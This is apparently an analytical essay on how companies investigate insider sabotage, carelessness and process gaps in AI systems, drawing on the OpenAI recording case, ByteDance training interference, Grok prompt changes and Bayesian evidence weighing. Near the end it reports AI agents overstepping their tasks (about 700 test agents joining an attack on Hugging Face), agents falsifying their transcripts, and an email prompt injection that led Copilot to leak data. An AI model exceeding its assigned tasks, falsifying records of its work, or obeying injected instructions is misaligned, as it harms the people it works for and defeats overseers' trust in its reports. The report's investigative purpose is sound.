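The subject's interview comes last, or close to it. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) tested one reason for this in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*. Eighty-two police trainees each questioned a mock suspect who had or had not stolen a wallet. The researchers had taught half the trainees to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given a full account, then compare the account with the evidence. These trainees judged correctly whether the suspect was lying about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the others. Guilty suspects who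 did not know what evidence the interviewer held tended to contradict it, while innocent ones described what they had done. The technique therefore also helps honest people, but it requires the interviewer to have the evidence already.

A case at Google shows that questioning a suspect early can produce a false explanation and warn the suspect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the indictment of a Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two China-based technology companies. According to the indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that the engineer had uploaded files to a personal account, and an investigator asked why. The engineer said the files were a record of work done at Google and signed a statement about deleting them. Within a week, the engineer had booked a one-way flight to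 Beijing. Google searched further back and found hundreds of earlier uploads only after it learned of the engineer's role at a Chinese start-up. A jury convicted the engineer in January 2026.

However, a late interview works badly for an honest engineer. Their memory of what they assumed at 2:10 fades within days, and by the time anyone asks, they may have noticed that their access has changed. If a company lawyer conducts the interview, the lawyer will normally begin by explaining that they represent the company, not the employee, and that the company may share what the employee says with the authorities. That warning is fair, but it is nearly the opposite of the promise behind a protected statement.

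The company then closes the case, disciplines the person or refers the matter to the police. Prosecutors, once involved, may ask the company not to discuss the case, because a defence lawyer can more easily challenge witnesses who have heard the evidence. Colleagues learn only that someone has left. A person who is cleared may never know they were investigated, and the engineers who could fix the missing review step may not be allowed to see what investigators learned about it.

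### The recording device at OpenAI

The best-documented recent example at an AI company is a criminal case still before the courts. According to the complaint, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. It was in a USB port on the back of a television, hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that someone had installed it on about 28 September. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

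ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had used its AI models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and had in this way identified a specific employee as the person who planted it. OpenAI then referred the matter to the FBI. The identification is the company's claim, and a court will want evidence that people can check for themselves.

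The complaint offers more ordinary evidence. Prosecutors allege that office cameras recorded an engineer near the room on several dates, though the engineer had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. An FBI affidavit describes hidden-camera footage of the engineer checking the device, and a still from the footage is dated 5 October. According to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026), security staff also allegedly found a bag the engineer had left in another room, containing a wallet, an identity card and a second recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that investigators also allege the engineer used a spouse's chatbot account to ask how to build a speech-triggered recorder and encrypt its memory card.

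FBI agents arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed the engineer the same day. The complaint stayed sealed until 13 October. Prosecutors have brought one charge, intercepting or trying to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

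Much of the argument since then has been about flight risk and motive. Prosecutors said that the engineer, a Saudi citizen, held a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October and was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that the judge refused bail on 19 October, finding a significant risk that the engineer would not return to court. On the one-way ticket, the defence said that 96 of the 138 airline bookings in the engineer's email since January 2021 were one-way, because meetings in the technology business often move at short notice. Prosecutors left the motive open in their filing, suggesting private business gain, help for a foreign government, or both.

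On 24 November the same judge allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors objected that this treated their unfinished investigation as complete, according to the news site Bot Mutiny. The engineer denies the charge of secret recording and is suspected of espionage but has not been charged with it.

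### Whether an open inquiry could have worked

If OpenAI had told all its staff on 30 September that it had found a recorder and asked anyone who knew about it to come forward, the person who planted it would have stayed away from the television, and the footage of 5 October would not exist. That person could also have destroyed the second recorder and any notes on how to decrypt the first. If the prosecution's account is right, the suspect already had a flight booked for 12 October and could have taken an earlier one. Even if that account is wrong, keeping the discovery quiet mattered, because an open appeal would have led several thousand people to guess at a culprit before anyone had looked at the camera recordings.

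An open inquiry also had less to offer here than in the pharmacy case. Nobody hides an encrypted recorder in an executive meeting room by accident, so finding it nearly settled the question of intent, which Reason's decision tree can't resolve for the 2:10 edit. Investigators still had to find out who hid it, and postmortems are bad at that. The case strongly supports secrecy when an act could hardly be innocent, but only weakly supports it for an ambiguous prompt change.

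The reasons for secrecy also weakened after the arrest. OpenAI could then ask its staff how someone without authority got into the room, and whether anybody had seen a colleague there and felt awkward reporting it. It would not need to suspect the staff it questioned, but it would have to question them separately because some might be witnesses at a trial.

Public officials made that conversation harder. On the day the court unsealed the complaint, the director of the FBI spoke of an attempt to capture communications about "super intelligence technology", and the director of national intelligence spoke of foreign threats, though the only charge was interception. An engineer with relatives abroad may well conclude that ordinary facts about their life, such as a one-way ticket, will count against them if they ever draw a security team's attention, which is a reason to tell the company less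 about anything.

### What AI companies publish about insider risk

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers took the recording case as a sign that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The most influential plan for such controls is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels. A company at the first level can probably stop amateurs, and one at the third can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The fifth level is meant to stop the most capable states. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, hardening the software through which staff use the models,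 and running an insider-threat programme.

By 2025 the companies had adopted parts of this. Google DeepMind's revised *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 tied its recommended security to RAND's levels and recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. In May 2025, when Anthropic activated stricter protections for a new model, it reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weight files are very large, copying them out under this limit takes a long time, which gives the security team a chance to notice the theft.

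Anthropic had narrowed the promise slightly that same month. Its revised policy excluded "sophisticated insiders" from that level's scope, meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Critics pointed out that these are the employees best placed to steal the weights. The company was at least candid about this limit, which is hard to avoid because somebody has to maintain those systems.

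OpenAI went further in dividing up information. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced "information tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project could know about it. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was inside the tent before discussing the model in a shared office. This permanent need-to-know rule limits what one spy can collect, but it also keeps information from engineers outside the tent who could recognise a hazard.

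Some of these measures hinder a safety investigator much more than others. Two-person rules and limits on outgoing data involve no accusation. A two-person rule for the pharmacy bot's prompt would have forced a saboteur to find an accomplice and given a hasty engineer a colleague who could ask about medicines. Tenting and close surveillance of individuals are more of a hindrance because they limit or record what people say to each other. The published measures also concentrate on stolen weights, but as far as OpenAI knows, no weights left the company in the recording case, and a bad prompt edit wouldn't involve them.

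### What monitoring does to the people being watched

Constant monitoring could make the problem worse. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, working slowly on purpose, damaging property and stealing equipment. Employers may monitor the workplaces where people already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored half cheated more. The researchers argue that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave that responsibility to whoever is watching. The effect was smaller when employees thought their employer treated them fairly.

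Cheating on an experimental task is very different from stealing model weights, and the wider evidence suggests that the effect of monitoring is small. A meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of about 0.09 between electronic monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation between employees. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more stress and slightly less job satisfaction, but had practically no relation to performance.

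Monitoring aimed at a specific kind of theft can work. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee followed 392 American restaurants that installed software to spot suspicious patterns in waiters' transactions. Identifiable theft fell by 22 per cent and revenue rose by about 7 per cent, mostly because the same waiters put more effort into selling. The software monitored transactions and not the waiters' conversations, and this difference may matter to an AI company deciding whether to log access to weights or to read its engineers' chats.

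In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore and other insider-threat researchers at Carnegie Mellon argued for a second kind of deterrent, positive incentives. They examined three things that might keep staff from turning against their employer: engagement with the job, ties to co-workers, and perceived organisational support, which is the belief that the organisation values people's work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly. Organisational support had the strongest link with fewer insider incidents. The survey was small and exploratory, and it cannot show whether low support came before the incidents, since an organisation may become less supportive after an insider betrays it.

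An earlier study of sabotage makes the mechanism plausible. The US Secret Service and CERT examined 49 attacks that insiders carried out on their organisations' computers between 1996 and 2002, and found that revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of them. Most of the attackers had a grievance that began at work. Fair treatment might have prevented some of those grievances, and a clumsy investigation of an innocent employee could create a new one. Fair treatment would do much less to stop a spy who takes the job to steal, or somebody like Jia Tan, whose loyalty was never to the project. Moore and colleagues therefore propose support alongside access controls and monitoring.

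Security staff can fairly answer the complaint that monitoring treats everyone as a suspect by pointing out that the same records clear people. If the pharmacy company logs which device opened each session, it can establish by mid-morning that the 2:10 edit came from an unknown machine in another country, and the engineer, who was asleep, never has to prove anything. Without the log, the company has only the account name, which implicates the engineer. In the OpenAI case, the defence used years of airline bookings in the engineer's own email to answer an inference prosecutors had drawn from one ticket.

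The reply holds for questions about who acted but is weaker for questions about why, because an honest engineer and a careful saboteur leave the same log. It also depends on who searches the records and what they look for. If only the security group can open the logs, the engineer has to rely on that group to check the whole team's edits as well.

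## Telling sabotage, carelessness and process gaps apart

An honest engineer and a careful saboteur can leave the same log because software mostly stores only what it needs to operate. The pharmacy company's deployment tool needed an account name, a time and the new text to publish the 2:10 edit, so it stored those but not the reason for the edit, which it didn't need. Some tools require a short note with every change, but the person making the change writes it, and a saboteur can write the same note an honest engineer would, such as "make answers more definite".

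Technical causes are easier to establish than a person's intent, since investigators can often repeat a technical failure but can't repeat a person's decision. Ezell and colleagues treat each possible cause of an AI agent's failure as a hypothesis and match it with the records that could test it, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. A person's intent sometimes leaves traces in messages, saved scripts or searches, and prosecutors in the OpenAI recording case rely partly on questions someone typed into a chatbot. More often, investigators have to infer intent from how the person behaved before and after the damage.

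### Months of apparent bad luck at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. Colleagues had spent months treating the damage as technical faults. The fullest account of those months is a long statement posted online in October 2026. Five former colleagues vouched for it by name, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), but no court has ruled on its allegations.

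By that account, the trouble started in March 2024 in LlamaGen, a small image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. It relied on another model's weights and would not train properly until its author downloaded a fresh copy of them. Nobody suspected that a person had damaged the old copy. Over the following months the failures shifted to Goku, a larger video-generation project that began in April. Its training runs failed every day or two at first, and later barely lasted two or three hours. The loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall during training, kept jumping upwards. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs in shifts around the clock, with handover meetings every morning and evening. Some team members began to doubt their own technical judgement.

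It was reasonable to suspect the machines first. 虎嗅网 cites figures from Meta, which trained one of its models on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A crash every day or two on a smaller project would not by itself suggest sabotage. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) explains that when a few machines out of many behave abnormally, a team cannot quickly tell whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code is at fault. Even if a run recovers after a change, that is weak evidence that the change fixed it, because the fault may have been intermittent.

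The colleagues say that the intern disguised the interference as this kind of random fault. They also say that the intern was in the debugging group chat, came to the meetings, and changed the attack code based on what the others planned to check next. The group had opened its discussions to everyone involved because its members trusted each other. If the colleagues are right, the intern used the meetings to keep track of the investigation, as a saboteur at the pharmacy company could use an afternoon postmortem.

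Engineers on the team solved the case before the security department got involved. According to the statement, as retold in 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a team member noticed strange code in the training software's data loader on one machine on the morning of 30 July. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. The team leader asked the intern why they had logged in, and the intern said it was to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence, so they did not pursue the matter that day. On 31 July another colleague found many scripts in the intern's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. Everybody stopped debugging and compared the scripts with the failures of the previous months. ByteDance's security team then questioned the intern, whom the company later dismissed.

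ByteDance gave a narrower account. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported the company's public confirmation that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks. The company said online claims of losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated and, according to TechNode (2024), that the interference had not affected official projects. In an internal notice of 5 November 2024, quoted in 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), it dated the attacks to June and July and attributed them to discontent with how the team allocated resources.

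The intern admitted to even less in a podcast released on 12 October 2026, describing how they had stopped or jammed another intern's programs by hand about five times in roughly ten days, using a program GPT had written. According to the intern, the other intern had been taking colleagues' GPUs and shutting down their work, and the team leader had not solved the problem after people complained. The intern called the interference a plain sort of justice but conceded that it was wrong, and denied ever being short of GPUs or touching anyone else's experiments. When the host asked whether the two interns had behaved alike, the intern said no, because the other one had administrator rights and acted more openly.

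Accounts also differ on what the intern said in 2024. ByteDance insiders told 申妈的朋友圈 that the intern had repeatedly denied the attacks, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours, and that the company sued partly for this reason. The intern denies blaming anyone, and says the visit to the police, made after checking with the company, was to try to find out who had written the anonymous posts.

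A Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against a former intern in November 2024. The company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) called it unusual to sue an intern, and for so large a sum. The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claims for 8 million yuan and an apology. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that the intern also had to forfeit all wages. The intern describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the award and the forfeited wages may overlap. ByteDance appealed. As of mid-October 2026, the appeal court had not decided and the text of the first ruling was not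 public.

The first ruling therefore establishes a breach of contract, but nothing the court has made public settles whether the interference lasted ten days or five months. Each party has had reasons to slant its account. The intern's new company had just raised nearly $30 million, ByteDance had an interest in making the damage look contained, and the colleagues had lost months of work. But even by the intern's own account the interruptions were deliberate, so just culture would not protect the intern, and a good motive would affect only the severity of the sanction. The case also involves process gaps. According to the colleagues, one intern could alter software that whole projects shared, and according to the intern, a dispute over GPUs went unresolved until somebody acted on their own.

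### How much each sign is worth

Concealment is the strongest of the usual signs of sabotage, but a lot depends on when it happened. Someone who disguises a change before it has done any damage expects trouble from it. The colleagues' statement alleges this at ByteDance, where scripts supposedly replaced parts of the shared software and then restored the files' old dates and ownership. An engineer who was just in a hurry would have no reason to do that. Concealment after the damage is weaker evidence because it mainly shows fear, and people who have made an honest mistake are also afraid if their company punishes mistakes. Marx's hospital worker with the mislabelled blood tube might lie about it just as readily as someone who had swapped the tubes on purpose. A missing record may not be concealment at all, since many systems delete old logs on a schedule unless someone extends the storage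 period.

Repeated damage is less likely to be an accident, but a process gap can also cause it. The pharmacy team pushed unreviewed edits every week and meant no harm. Investigators learn more from whether the damage changes when people try to stop it, because a saboteur who loses one route looks for another, while a faulty script keeps failing in the same way. Investigators can also easily see a pattern in hindsight where there was none. After the ByteDance team found the scripts, it could match them to months of unexplained failures, some of which were surely ordinary crashes like the hundreds Meta recorded. Comparing the number of crashes before and after the intern lost access would give a better estimate of how many the intern caused.

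Investigators can look for suspects among those who benefited, but benefit alone proves little. The former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets stood to benefit through a start-up in China, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours to agree on all 14 counts. Unlike a thief, who ends up holding something that investigators can find, a saboteur may gain only another person's failure. According to the colleagues at ByteDance, Goku and the intern's own project started with similar numbers of GPUs, and management began to favour Goku in June. That would give the intern a motive, which the intern denies, but it would give much the same motive to anyone else on the losing project. The pharmacy engineer also stood to gain a smoother demonstration from the edit, without wishing to harm any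 customer.

Monitoring software is good at spotting departures from a person's usual work, but these are weak evidence of intent. People open unusual parts of a system when something has broken, and an intern who is helping to debug has a plausible reason to log in to a colleague's machine, which may be why the answer about studying the code held up for a day. A skilled saboteur also acts within their usual work. Jia Tan planted the backdoor in XZ Utils while preparing releases, which was Jia Tan's normal job. A departure from habit is much better evidence that someone else is using the account.

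Prompt self-reporting, by contrast, suggests an honest mistake, and it is stronger evidence of one than silence is of sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that half of honest staff report their own mistake within the hour and a tenth of saboteurs do so as a cover. A report then cuts the odds of sabotage against an honest mistake to a fifth, while silence raises them only 1.8 times (90 per cent of saboteurs stay silent, against 50 per cent of honest staff). Managers tend to treat silence as stronger evidence than that. But a third of the European pilots in the survey described earlier admitted to missing or incomplete reports, and the pharmacy engineer may have been silent only because they were asleep.

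The best evidence of a process gap is that colleagues took the same shortcut, which a company can usually check by counting. If 11 of 12 prompt engineers pushed unreviewed edits last quarter, investigators can learn almost nothing about any one of them from a missing approval. But a high count doesn't prove innocence, because a saboteur can copy the local habits. Reason's substitution test can clear a saboteur for the same reason.

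Neither carelessness nor a process gap involves a wish to do damage, so to tell them apart investigators need to know whether a rule existed, whether the person knew about it, whether the tool enforced it and how many others broke it. An engineer who was the only one on the team to override a working approval step was probably careless. If there was no approval step, that gap explains how the edit got through, but someone who rewrote a medical bot's instructions without thinking about medicines may still have been careless. The company does not have to choose between these two explanations, because both call for some repair.

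### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows roughly how much such signs should change an investigator's view. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Suppose that one in 200 incidents caused by staff is sabotage and the other 199 are honest, resulting from carelessness or a process gap. Suppose also that 80 per cent of sabotage cases and 5 per cent of honest ones involve an unreviewed overnight change. Out of 20,000 incidents, 100 are then sabotage and 19,900 are honest. Eighty of the sabotage cases and 995 of the honest ones involve such a change, which makes 1,075 in all. If an investigator knows only that an incident involved an unreviewed overnight change, the probability of sabotage is 80 in 1,075, or about 7 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent.

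Many people would guess something nearer 80 per cent, but as with the software alerts discussed earlier, honest staff far outnumber saboteurs.

Now suppose the investigator also finds concealment, which occurs in 60 per cent of sabotage cases and 2 per cent of honest ones. If concealment is independent of the overnight change, meaning that within each group people who made such a change hide things no more and no less often than the rest, then 48 of the 80 saboteurs concealed something and about 20 of the 995 honest staff did. That makes 48 out of 68, or about 71 per cent. The same steps are shorter in the form of odds:

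odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often the sign occurs in sabotage ÷ how often it occurs in honest cases)

The odds start at 1 to 199. The overnight change multiplies them by 80/5, which is 16, and concealment by 60/2, which is 30. The result is 480 to 199, again about 71 per cent.

Independence is a large assumption here. An honest engineer who skipped review overnight has reason to be embarrassed, and so is more likely than other honest staff to conceal something afterwards. The investigator would then be partly counting the same fact twice. The next table keeps the concealment rate for saboteurs at 60 per cent and varies only the rate for these honest engineers.

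| Honest staff with an overnight change who conceal something | Number out of 995 | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 5 | 91% |
| 2% (independence) | about 20 | 71% |
| 10% | about 100 | 33% |
| 20% | 199 | 19% |

The top row would suit a relaxed team where night edits are normal and nobody feels a need to hide them. The bottom row would suit a company that dismisses people for mistakes. Punishing mistakes therefore makes the security team's job harder too, because once honest staff learn to hide things, the team can no longer identify saboteurs by their concealment.

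The team's habits matter even more for the first sign. If colleagues all push unreviewed edits at night, so that such an edit appears in 60 per cent of honest cases rather than 5, finding one raises the probability of sabotage only from 0.5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. It is therefore worth an hour of a security team's time to count other people's edits before looking into one person's life.

The starting figure, the assumed share of incidents that are sabotage, is the weakest part of the calculation. If one incident in 1,000 is sabotage, the two signs together give a probability of about 32 per cent, and if one in 20 is, they give 96 per cent. A company that does not know which rate is closer to the truth should not write "71 per cent" in anyone's file. It can still use the method to check its reasoning, especially by asking how often innocent people would show the same sign.

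### When to act on a suspicion

A company can act before it is certain, and how sure it needs to be depends on what it could lose by being wrong in either direction.

Let p be the probability of sabotage. Call the cost of acting against an honest person F, for false alarm, and the cost of failing to act against a saboteur M, for miss. Both are extra costs, over and above what the right decision would have cost. If the company acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × M. Acting is the better choice when

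(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the company should act once p is above

p* = F / (F + M)

The threshold belongs to a particular action, so one investigation has several. The sums in this table are again illustrative.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and keep the logs | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
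| Suspend the account for a day | $5,000 | $95,000 | 5% |
| Accuse or dismiss the person | $450,000 | $50,000 | 90% |

Copying logs takes some storage and an hour of work, and offends nobody if the company does it every time. Losing them may make the truth impossible to recover. The threshold for copying them, 0.1 per cent, is below the 0.5 per cent at which the example began, so the company should preserve the logs after every incident that staff may have caused, even before there is a suspect. Suspending the account is also justified at 7 per cent, the probability after the overnight change, but an accusation is not justified even at 71 per cent.

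In the table, a miss does less harm in each successive row because each step makes the next less urgent. Once the company has copied the logs and shut the account, a saboteur can do little more through it, and waiting a week before accusing anyone does little harm. A company that has done neither is under pressure to confront somebody at once. Waiting also brings more evidence, which the formula leaves out and which is another reason to delay an irreversible step.

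Security teams can fairly point out that M is sometimes enormous. If a model's weights are leaving the company's systems, or customers are being told to mix dangerous medicines, even a 1 per cent chance can justify cutting off an account within minutes. Safety investigators can reply that companies tend to underestimate F, because most of the harm from a false accusation falls on the employee, and the rest comes from colleagues deciding not to make reports, which no budget records. Both arguments fit the formula but apply to different rows of the table, so a company can accept the first when it suspends an account and the second when it considers a dismissal.

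Some very simple steps would have helped early in the ByteDance case. When a fresh copy of the weights fixed LlamaGen in March, comparing it with the old copy would have shown that somebody or something had changed the file. For Goku, routinely checking the installed training software against the published original would have revealed the change. Both checks can be done without accusing anyone, and both would also catch a file corrupted by a failing disk. On 30 July the team leader questioned the intern before anyone had looked through the intern's directory. The scripts were still there the next day, but a more nervous person would have deleted them overnight, leaving the team with a login record and an innocent explanation.

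### A stolen account or an AI agent

The calculation assumed that a member of staff caused the incident, but an account name does not establish who used the account. Suppose that among 200 incidents traced to staff accounts, one is sabotage by the account's owner, one is sabotage by an outsider who stole the account, and 198 are honest mistakes. Suppose also that the outsider is as likely as the saboteur to act overnight and to hide it. If an incident shows both signs, the probability is about 41 per cent that the owner sabotaged the system, 41 per cent that an outsider did, and 17 per cent that it was an honest mistake. The probability that someone hostile used the account is therefore about 83 per cent, which is ample reason to suspend it. But allowing for a stolen account lowers the probability that the engineer is guilty from 71 per cent to 41, even though the evidence is the same.

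Investigators can often tell whether an engineer or someone else used the engineer's account from the session's device and network records, a recent password reset, or badge or phone records that show the engineer was elsewhere. A foreign login does not prove that an outsider used the account, because engineers travel and some connect through private networks that hide their location. A login from the engineer's usual laptop suggests that the engineer used the account, but an outsider who has infected the laptop can also work from it. A saboteur may also deliberately leave a screen unlocked in a shared office so they can later claim that anyone could have done it.

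An AI agent is harder to recognise because it may work on the engineer's own laptop, under the engineer's account, on a task the engineer set. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes, after which the computer no longer worked. Outsiders can also take control of agents. In another example from Ezell and colleagues, people testing Microsoft's Copilot for weaknesses put instructions in an email that led the assistant to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

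When an agent made the edit, the pharmacy company has to find where the damaging instruction came from. It needs the wording of the task and everything the agent read before it acted. If the engineer told the agent to make the bot hide its doubts, the agent was only a tool, and the company still has to determine what the engineer intended. The same applies to the ByteDance intern, who decided to run the program that GPT had written. If the instruction came from a web page or an email, the company is dealing with an outside attack. If nobody gave the instruction, the engineer only set a task, perhaps with wider permissions than it needed. A saboteur may also blame an agent, which is another reason to keep the agent's records separate from the engineer's files.

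AI agents acting on their own can cause damage that looks like the work of a hostile insider. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was running in a test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. Investigators therefore need to check such transcripts against other evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

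For the 2:10 edit, the company would corroborate the agent's transcript by comparing it with records the agent could not have changed, such as the deployment tool's log and the network traffic from the engineer's laptop. If they conflict, the company should not use the transcript to implicate or clear the engineer until it knows why.

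## When companies blame a person and when they blame a process

A company may have to explain publicly why its AI system failed, and its own staff will read the explanation too. The pharmacy company could truthfully say that an engineer changed the prompt without asking anyone, or that its deployment tool let a prompt edit go live without review. Its other engineers will expect to be blamed publicly for their own next mistake if the company blames their colleague, but probably not if it blames the tool.

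### Three Grok failures at xAI

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a reply on X from Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering. Babuschkin wrote that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should".

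Babuschkin didn't name the employee, though colleagues could probably identify them from the description. In other, kinder replies reported by eWeek, Babuschkin said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, that everyone on the team was loved, and that people make mistakes. Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, and The Decoder (2025) reports that it slipped through review before a larger update went live. An outsider learns more about the cause from this review failure than from the employee's previous job. If reviewers saw the line and let it pass, the substitution test would probably favour the employee. VentureBeat reports that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review.

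At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had violated its policies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that, by the company's account, someone had circumvented its code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

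News coverage made this explanation more personal than it was. CNN reported that xAI had blamed a "rogue employee", but it quotes that phrase only from a reply generated by Grok, and a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out that the company's statement did not mention an employee. Gizmodo suspected Musk but admitted it had no proof. CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or dismissed anyone and got no answer. xAI implied there was a culprit and then said nothing more, which left everyone who could edit the prompt under some suspicion.

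In May, xAI attributed the problem to one person's action, but all the measures it promised were about procedure. If one bad employee had been the whole problem, xAI could have dismissed that employee and left the review process alone. The company may have privately tightened its reviews after February, but if so, the tighter reviews failed within three months.

In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic insults, and this time xAI blamed code. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July had changed code that fed into the bot. The update, which ran for 16 hours, restored outdated instructions that altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. Musk had instead said that the bot was too compliant and that users had exploited this.

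The July account is much better on mechanism than the other two, with a time, a duration and a faulty component, but it is weaker on decisions. Before xAI published it, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) had reported that a weekend update told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that instruction on the Tuesday. Somebody had wanted the bot to behave that way, and an explanation based on code paths puts no blame on that person or anyone else. This is fair to an engineer who merged an update without knowing what it would revive, but less obviously fair when a manager chose the bot's tone.

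### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released a routine update of Claude Code, its AI coding tool, that accidentally included a file meant for internal debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that contained the tool's full source code. Developers copied it within hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features* puts the total at about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. The archive contained no model weights.

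Anthropic's spokesperson called this a packaging issue caused by human error, but Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed the process. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* quotes a post in which Cherny wrote that "it's never an individual's fault" and that the fault lies with the process, the culture or the infrastructure. Here the team had relied on a manual step that it should have automated. The Times of India's *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of $2.5 billion coding tool, makes a ‘clarification’* reports that Anthropic fired no one. When somebody on X asked whether the person responsible was "still breathing", Cherny said he fully trusted them and that anyone could have made the same mistake by accident. He was applying the substitution test, although he gave no reasons for his conclusion.

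For *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) asked Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, to review the leak. Paz thought someone had probably taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed them. Paz also said that the several checks a large company usually has before a release did not seem to have been in place, which is hard to reconcile with his view that someone bypassed them.

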